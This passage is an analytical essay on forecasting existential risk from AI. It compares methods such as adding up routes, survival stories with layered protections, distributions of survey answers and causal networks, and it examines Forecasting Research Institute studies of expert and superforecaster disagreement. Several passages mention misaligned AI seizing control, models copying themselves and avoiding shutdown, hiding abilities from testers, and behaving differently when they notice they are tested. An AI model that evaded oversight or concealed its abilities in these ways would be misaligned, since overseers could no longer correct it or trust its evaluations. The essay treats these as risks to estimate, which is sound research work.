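Forecasters can include routes to extinction such as Critch's, without counting any future twice, by dividing up the possible futures differently. They can do this in several ways, and each answers some of the objections but has its own bias.

### Adding up the routes

The most direct fix is to list the routes to catastrophe and add up their probabilities. The sum is right only if each future is counted under a single route, and many futures involve more than one. For example, a general might seize power with an obedient AI army that turns on him ten years later. One workable rule is to count each future under the route that first makes the loss irrecoverable. This example would count as misuse if the general's rule was already impossible to end when the army turned on him, and as takeover by misaligned AI if people could still have overthrown him.

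Here is an example for existential catastrophe in 1,000 futures. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Futures in which it happens at some point | Futures in which it first makes the loss irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI seizes control | 70 | 60 |
| People misuse obedient AI | 30 | 25 |
| People gradually lose their influence | 50 | 30 |
| A weakened society collapses | 12 | 10 |
| Anything else | 8 | 5 |
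| Total | 170 | 130 |

The middle column counts a future once for every route that occurs in it, so it totals 17% instead of the correct 13%. A three-stage product would account for most of the first row, and the other rows add what it omits. The rule also makes degrees of misalignment easier to handle, because the forecaster only has to say what made the loss permanent and doesn't have to grade how misaligned the AI is in each future.

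Closing a route could save fewer futures than the last column lists for it. Suppose alignment research prevented all 60 takeovers, but 15 of those futures then ended in a coup or in gradual disempowerment. The total would fall from 130 to 85, rather than to the 70 left after subtracting all 60.

This method tends to bias the estimate upward, since someone who gives every route on a long list a respectable-looking probability will end up with a high total. But if forecasters behave like the people who judged why a car won't start, they will put too little in the "anything else" row.

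### How much the three stages leave out

If the omitted routes account for a share s of the total risk, the total is the three-stage product divided by 1 − s. A share of one half doubles the estimate, and a share of three quarters quadruples it.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5.1% for the routes his premises omit, which makes their share of the total 16% to 28%, well below the half that he treated as a rough ceiling. One of his outside reviewers gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 30% and put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%, so the omitted share is 14% to 25%. Soares gave no figure for his addition. For the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, the share is about three quarters. Much of the spread comes from whether they count misuse, as the blogger does and Carlsmith doesn't.

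A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) shows how much one exclusion can change an estimate. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk about out-of-control AGI, using premises adapted from Carlsmith and assuming that somebody builds AGI. One added step was that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. Respondents gave this an average probability of 62.5%, so the product of the averages, 18.7%, leaves out the other 37.5% of futures at that step. If AGI with such a task caused an existential catastrophe as often as out-of-control AGI did, including those futures would raise the total to 29.9%. That assumption may overstate how often such misuse would cause a catastrophe, and the author acknowledges that some of the questions were ambiguous, but the respondents clearly didn't regard misuse as negligible.

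### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They find four main possibilities:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
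4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection. For each layer they suppose that the earlier ones have failed, estimate the chance that this one fails too, and multiply the four results. They don't settle on one set of numbers, but work out what several imaginary people should believe:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
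|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

After raising difficulties for each of the four stories, they conclude that the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They also argue more briefly that anyone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk from exceeding 5%.

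These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. They cover a few thousand years, while his stops at 2070, and they include near-extinction and loss of personal autonomy as well as extinction. But they exclude futures in which AI has political control over humanity and leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives, even though that would count as disempowerment.

Asking for survival stories puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to say what they expect to save us. This is useful because "it will probably be fine" can rest on as many unstated assumptions as a prediction of doom. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so middling probabilities still give a low total risk, and each extra layer lowers it. The paper puts the risk at roughly 24% to 81% for somebody who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of saving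 us. The lower figure should be 32%, and the mistake happens to show the effect of an extra layer, since five layers would give 24%.

Cappelen and colleagues also mistakenly write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three.

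Carlsmith's product is a lower bound, but the product for survival stories would be an upper bound if any layer that worked were certain to save humanity, because something not on the list might save us too (Cappelen and colleagues allow for adding "other survival stories"). In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that one working layer may not be enough. If the risk is accumulative, as in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a technical plateau doesn't end the danger, because AI that has stopped improving can still make society fragile as it spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces.

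Both corrections can matter. On the moderate optimist's figures, out of 1,600 futures, a technical plateau saves 800, a ban saves 400, alignment saves 200, oversight saves 100, and the last 100 are lost. If 4% of the plateau futures end in an accumulative collapse, and people misuse aligned AI to destroy humanity in 8% of the alignment futures, another 32 and 16 futures are lost, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.25%. If something unlisted also rescues 20 of the last 100, the risk falls to 8%. These added figures are invented, but the plateau, which seemed the safest layer, adds the most losses because so many futures depend on it.

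Cappelen and colleagues could reply that AI capable of bringing down society is by definition powerful enough to threaten humanity, so those 32 futures never had a plateau. Their definition of a technical plateau already rules out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. But a stricter definition makes a plateau less likely, so a forecaster who adopts it has to lower the 50%.

The layers also affect one another. Vredenburgh agrees with the paper that an accident is more likely than calm reflection to lead to a ban, but she doubts that accidents would serve as warnings when risk accumulates. Banks that ran short of cash could once borrow from other banks, so their difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules until the whole system was close to failing. Preventing accidents also has a drawback, since each accident avoided is one fewer occasion for a ban.

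Another commentator, Rory Svarc of Arb Research, thinks the paper overstates the danger. He argues that it fails to establish that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity at all. If he is right, the alignment story should have a higher probability, and raising it from 50% to 90% would cut the moderate optimist's risk to 1.25%.

### Lasting security

Humanity could survive until 2070 and still not be safe afterwards. In a forum discussion of Grace's counterarguments, one participant, who put the risk from AI at about 80%, proposed asking of every hopeful scenario whether existential risk would then be low and stay low, and listing the obstacles wherever the answer was no. One of Carlsmith's reviewers made a similar point with board games, in which good players think about positions they could expect to win from. The reviewer argued that Carlsmith's premises draw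 attention to whether particular AI systems would take over, when humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems.

This target can change the estimate greatly. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% in every decade after 2070, the chance over 500 years is 64%. If people remove the danger after two decades, the total chance is 4%. Another participant doubted that risk builds up through small independent chances, and the first calculation also assumes that every such world is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that half of these worlds face a 4% chance every decade and the other half face none. The average in the first decade is still 2%, but the chance over 500 years is 44%, because the worlds that last are mostly the safe ones.

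Estimating the probability of lasting security reverses the burden of proof, since an optimist now has to explain how the danger ends. It also reverses the bias, because if security requires several achievements and a forecaster gives each a modest probability, security will look unlikely whatever the evidence. Carlsmith told his reviewer that the broader target would also include the misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures without an obvious catastrophe, and risks unrelated to AI. A forecaster can reasonably estimate all of these together, but shouldn't call the result the risk from misaligned AI.

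### Distributions in place of single numbers

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses stages like Carlsmith's but includes the whole range of survey answers for each one. The author picked a random respondent's answer to each question, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of all the runs was about 1.6%, which the author called the best estimate.

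Many of the runs came out low because a high probability at one stage can't make up for a low one at another. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth at 100% leaves the result unchanged. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about which average to take.

Suppose that a catastrophe needs two independent stages, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with equal probability. Multiplying the two chances gives four equally likely cases of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary mean is 25% and their geometric mean is 9%. The fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens is $25, even though three of the four cases are at 9% or below. In 400 such situations, 100 of each kind, the event would happen about 100 times, so a bookmaker who sold one of these bets on each situation for $9 would take in $3,600 and pay out about $10,000.

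Geometric means of probabilities also don't generally add up to 100%. In the same four cases, the chances of avoiding the event are 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%. Their geometric mean is 63%, which adds up to only 72% with the 9% for the event itself. The essay's author later explained that the averages were of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which do give probabilities that add up to 100%. In the example, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 12.5%, still half of what the bookmaker needs.

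The essay's results conflict with its best estimate of 1.6%. If 5% of the runs have a risk of at least 50%, those runs add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the runs was about 9.7%. Because the procedure draws each answer independently, that mean should equal the product of the arithmetic mean answers for each stage, however widely the answers vary. Uncertainty about the stages therefore doesn't lower the probability that matters for a bet.

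The method comes from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. The essay quotes an illustration in which God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but it would not be surprising to find none. That is right, but the 50% chance of finding none is itself an ordinary average of 0% and 100%. The mistake was to use the average number of civilisations to judge whether any exist. In the AI case, the estimate is already the probability that a catastrophe happens.

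In the discussion of the essay, several people defended averaging odds as a way to combine the opinions of forecasters who have studied the same question. There are reasonable arguments on both sides, but that is a different problem from averaging over ways the world might be. Averaging odds also doesn't fix another flaw in the procedure. A single run can combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answers about everything else, which discards whatever common causes each respondent had in mind. When the author multiplied each person's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%.

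The result is also low because the estimate requires several steps for catastrophe rather than for survival. If survival required the two uncertain stages in the example instead, the same geometric mean would give survival a 9% chance. One commenter predicted that a similar survey built around many alternative routes to catastrophe would give far higher estimates, and considered those just as misleading.

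Distributions are more useful for deciding what to find out. The author compared the problem to buying a house where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. A buyer who knows only this average might just take out insurance. If the risk is 50% in houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% in the others, the buyer should first find out who did the wiring. The comparison is good, but it depends on a fact that someone could check, such as who did the wiring. The spread in the survey is a spread of opinions, so it doesn't support the author's claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

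### Networks of causes

A network puts such facts into the calculation. It draws an arrow from each cause to whatever the cause affects, and gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. Here is a small one, with invented numbers, for futures in which people have built capable AI:

| | Sudden progress (30% of futures) | Gradual progress (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is misaligned | 60% | 20% |
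| Chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it isn't | 5% | 2% |
| Total chance of catastrophe | 32% | 3.6% |

Weighting the two totals by 30% and 70% gives 12.1%, of which misaligned AI accounts for 10.4 percentage points. Averaging each row first would give 32% for misalignment and 22% for catastrophe given misalignment, and multiplying them would give only 7% for misaligned AI. The 7% figure is too low because the probability of sudden progress rises from 30% to 56% given misalignment. The network makes that adjustment automatically and can also include misuse and other routes to catastrophe.

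The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to map the whole problem in this way, building on earlier work by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* expected it to give a definitive view of what the numbers should be. A network can't do that by itself, because its probabilities have to come from the same people who disagree about the three stages. It also needs many more probabilities than the three-stage estimate. An event with five yes-or-no causes takes 32 conditional probabilities, most of them about situations nobody has considered before. Leaving out an arrow between two events assumes that they are independent once the causes in the network are known, so a network that omits an important common cause repeats the original error in a less noticeable form.

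### Guessing the whole as a check

A forecaster can also estimate the whole probability directly and compare it with the product of the step probabilities. Respondents to the survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave both a direct estimate and a probability for each step. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of the average step probabilities was 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

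The direct estimates are about a quarter and a third higher, a gap in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. Misuse can't explain it, because both questions were about out-of-control AGI. But respondents may have included futures in which one of the listed steps is false, and averaging each column of answers separately can also create a gap. The author thought the two figures agreed fairly well.

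The check works only if the two estimates are made separately, and most of the superforecasters' totals and products were not. It is better to write down the direct guess first, for the same outcome and deadline, and then look for the source of any difference. Averaging the two figures would hide that difference. A vivid story can raise a direct guess, so a difference does not necessarily mean that the product is wrong.

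Suppose a forecaster's direct guess is 20%, but the three stages, at 80%, 40% and 25%, multiply to 8%. If the forecaster can name omitted routes worth 5 percentage points, 7 points of the 12-point gap remain unexplained. To close the rest by changing only the catastrophe stage, the forecaster would have to raise it from 25% to 47%. A forecaster who can't believe 47% and doesn't want to change the other two stages should lower the direct guess.

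## What the stages can say about disagreement and evidence

Comparing someone's direct estimate of extinction risk with the product of their estimates for each stage can expose an inconsistency in their beliefs. People also compare two forecasters' estimates stage by stage to find where they disagree, as Carlsmith did with the superforecasters' estimates of his premises. The stages also seem to help show which estimates new evidence should change. If a new model does far better on a programming benchmark, it is natural to raise the estimate for capability and leave the one for misalignment alone, because a test of skill doesn't measure what a system is trying to do.

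### How capability evidence moves the other numbers

Suppose a forecaster starts with 30% for capable AI by some deadline, 20% for misalignment and 30% for catastrophe, which multiply to 1.8%. After seeing new benchmark results, the forecaster doubles the capability estimate to 60%. If the other two estimates stay fixed, the total doubles to 3.6%. But AI that is more likely to arrive by the deadline will probably also arrive sooner, which leaves less time for alignment research and for governments to prepare. If the forecaster therefore raises misalignment to 30% and catastrophe to 40%, the total is 7.2%, four times the original.

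The forecaster can reach 7.2% without changing any opinion about how hard alignment is. These beliefs produce exactly the numbers above:

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival, before the benchmark results | 6% | 24% |
| Chance of arrival, after the results | 36% | 24% |
| Chance that it is misaligned if it arrives | 40% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned | 45% | 20% |

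The results add 30 percentage points to early arrival and change nothing else in the table. But the misalignment stage is an average over early and late arrivals, and early arrivals now make up three fifths of the futures with capable AI, up from one fifth. That raises the average from 20% to 30%, and the catastrophe stage rises from 30% to 40% for the same reason. Someone with these beliefs would therefore be wrong to keep the later factors fixed.

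Capability evidence also bears on misuse and gradual disempowerment, which can happen without misalignment. Suppose these routes lead to catastrophe in 5% of futures where AI is capable but not misaligned. Before the benchmark results, they add 1.2 percentage points (30% × 80% × 5%), for a total of 3%. If the shorter time to prepare raises the 5% to 8%, they add 3.4 points after the results (60% × 70% × 8%), for a total of 10.6%. A forecaster who changes only the capability stage and ignores these routes will estimate 3.6%.

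Testers can get more direct evidence about the misalignment stage well before any catastrophe, since they already measure how often current models take actions nobody asked for. Suppose the forecaster thinks this rate has a 60% chance of rising over the next two years if capable AI is going to be misaligned, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A rise would lift the probability of the misalignment stage from 20% to 33%, and no rise would lower it to 12.5%. With the other two stages at 30% each, the total extinction risk would be 3% after a rise and 1.1% without one. The evidence would be weaker if models behaved differently when they noticed they were being tested.

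### "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk"

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, most of whom worked on AI safety or related research. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely moved closer. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

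The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. If AI permanently ruled a billion comfortable people, humanity would be disempowered, but that would not meet this definition. One concerned participant's estimate fell because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, so their overall view was not much more optimistic.

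At first sight the capability stage explains none of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But when the Institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median answers were 2450 and 2045. If "capable" means powerful enough for that, the groups disagree a great deal about capability. Suppose that the sceptics gave such AI a 10% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 80%. The capability stage would then account for a factor of eight in a total gap of about 167, leaving a factor of 21 for the later stages. (Displacing humans also requires more than ability, so this definition moves part of the catastrophe stage into the capability stage.)

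The gap shrank when the Institute asked about less extreme outcomes and a longer period.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

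The severe harms were extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Most of the narrowing comes from including the milder harms, and the rest from the longer period. But the narrowing depends partly on using ratios. In percentage points, the groups were further apart on the deaths of 60% of people (31 points) than on existential catastrophe (20 points).

The two groups nearly agree on the risk over 1,000 years, but they differ on when it falls. The concerned group put almost all of the risk before 2100 and only about 4% after it, so they seem to think humanity will be fairly safe if it gets through this century. The sceptics put most of it after 2100. The two groups could therefore agree on the total and still want different policies now.

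A three-stage comparison would leave out misuse, which would make the sceptics look even less worried than they are. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction by 2100, the median probabilities were 0.03% among the sceptics and 0.5% in the concerned group, a ratio of 17. For AI causing extinction intentionally, they were 0.02% and 12%, a ratio of 600. If we add each group's medians for these two routes and for accidental extinction (0.01% among the sceptics), misuse makes up half of the sceptics' extinction risk but only about 3% of the concerned group's. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one kind of misuse, giving a 4% chance of a large fall in well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

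### What short-term evidence could settle

The participants and the Institute's staff proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. The Institute collected forecasts on the most promising ones. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

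If testers found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%, so they would end up further apart, not at a middle position. They would move closer only if testers found nothing, in which case the concerned participant's estimate would drop to 19.4%.

These effects are small partly because your present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of news that would raise it to 1%. The groups' answers also suggest that they are uncertain about different stages. The table gives each group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030.

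| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI reaches a set level of programming ability | 25% | 16% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

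An alignment breakthrough would transform the concerned group's estimate and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics cared more about whether anything could kill everyone, which belongs to the catastrophe stage. Progress in programming, the clearest example of capability evidence in the table, would worry the concerned group and tell the median sceptic nothing. (The concerned group would have chosen the experts who judged the alignment solution, which may be one reason why the sceptics gave it so little weight.)

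Even people who accept that capability evidence affects the later stages disagree about whether it makes them more or less likely. The Institute asked how the probability of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said it would rise, eight said it would fall and four saw no effect. Two members of the concerned group, whom the report calls Vincent and Stella, gave answers that imply starting probabilities of about 30% and 10%. Vincent would raise his to 60% after such growth, because he thought that economically useful AI and AI that could doom the world would have a lot in common. Stella would lower hers to 1%. The question excluded output from AI that humans didn't control, so she would take such growth to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Raising the later factors in response to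 faster progress, as the worked example does, is therefore one reasonable choice, but benchmark scores alone don't determine whether to make it.

The METR question is also hard to assign to a stage. It was about what models can do, but the Institute labelled a ten-minute version of it "Evidence of misalignment". One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if testers had found the abilities. They argued that a misaligned system clever enough to have these abilities would be foolish to reveal them, so a system that did reveal them was probably aligned.

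All of these figures depend on people predicting how they would change their minds, which they may do badly. The Institute asked the concerned group to suppose that AI had caused two deadly events by 2030, the second worse than the first. Their median probability of existential catastrophe was 37% when they had about ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had about an hour. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. But six lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six gave the political response to AI as the reason. This resembles the difference between supposing that something has happened and learning that it has, although the political response they saw wasn't the same as the policies in the questions.

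The project followed a larger 2022 tournament in which experts gave AI a median 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Under the argument for deference, equal accuracy is no reason to move towards either group's view of the later stages.

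### Did extinction estimates move with timelines?

If a faster arrival leaves less time to prepare, people who come to expect AI sooner should also raise their estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, might have shown whether they do. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with answers from about nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

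The survey repeated only this question, so it doesn't show how far expected dates for AGI had moved. In 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The published results include no extinction estimates from either year, so they can't show whether those changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the next survey in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives respondents' estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by then, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress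 raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

The capability stage is unlikely to explain the whole fivefold difference. If it did, AI capable of causing such a catastrophe this century would have to be a fifth as likely after a slow start as after a fast one, and so have at most a 20% chance after a slow start. Yet the median expert in the previous survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Many of the experts must also have raised the later factors or the risk from misuse. But they were comparing two imagined worlds, so their answers don't show how much living through rapid progress would change their minds. Killing a tenth of humanity also falls far short of extinction.

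The same survey offers some evidence about routes that don't need misalignment. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies would stay at about two. Those who expected more pointed to AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression. These forecasts are relevant to coups and gradual disempowerment, but only at the level of single countries.

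Superforecasters were no less worried than experts about smaller disasters. In the survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, they gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62%. This fits the earlier evidence that superforecasters mostly doubt whether serious harm would grow into a permanent loss of control.

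### Why imperfect stages can still beat two totals

Defenders of the three-stage calculation can accept all of this and still prefer it to comparing bare totals. Suppose one forecaster gives the stages 30%, 20% and 30%, and another gives 90%, 20% and 10%. Both totals are 1.8%, so the two seem to agree. But if somebody builds capable AI and nothing else changes, the first forecaster should raise their estimate to 6% and the second to 2%. The stage estimates show this difference in advance, and show that it comes from how well each forecaster expects people to cope with misaligned AI.

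The Institute's project supports this defence. From open discussion, Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement: when AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first belongs to the capability stage, the second to the misalignment stage and the other two mostly to the catastrophe stage. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly concludes that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, with moral conflict playing a smaller part.

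That analysis also found that people differ over what intelligence and control are. This is a problem for the defence, because the stages locate a disagreement only if both sides mean the same thing by "capable" and "misaligned" and have the same catastrophe and deadline in mind. Otherwise they can seem to disagree when they accept the same numbers, like the two people who drew the line for misalignment in different places. Even if they agree on the wording, they may interpret it differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong pointed out that a model might count as avoiding deactivation if its remaining copies could start new ones, or only if it could break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. If someone who expects AI to be dangerous pictures the harder feat and someone who doesn't pictures the easier one, they may react differently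 to the question even if they would react identically to the same event.

Besides sharing definitions, each person has to keep estimating the later stages conditional on the earlier ones as evidence comes in, and give a separate probability for routes to extinction that the three stages omit. Without that probability, two people could agree on all three stages and still disagree widely about the total risk.

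The choice of stages can favour one side. A concerned participant in the Institute's project, under the name Teshi, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success", meaning that several things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so extinction is unlikely. Teshi and many others in the concerned group started, like Soares, from what must go right for humanity to survive. Three sceptics named the long chain of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. If both groups estimate only the three stages, they adopt the sceptics' starting point, and the dispute over where to start won't show up in any of the factors. They can reveal it by also estimating survival step by step, as Soares advised, and checking whether each person's two answers add up to 100%.
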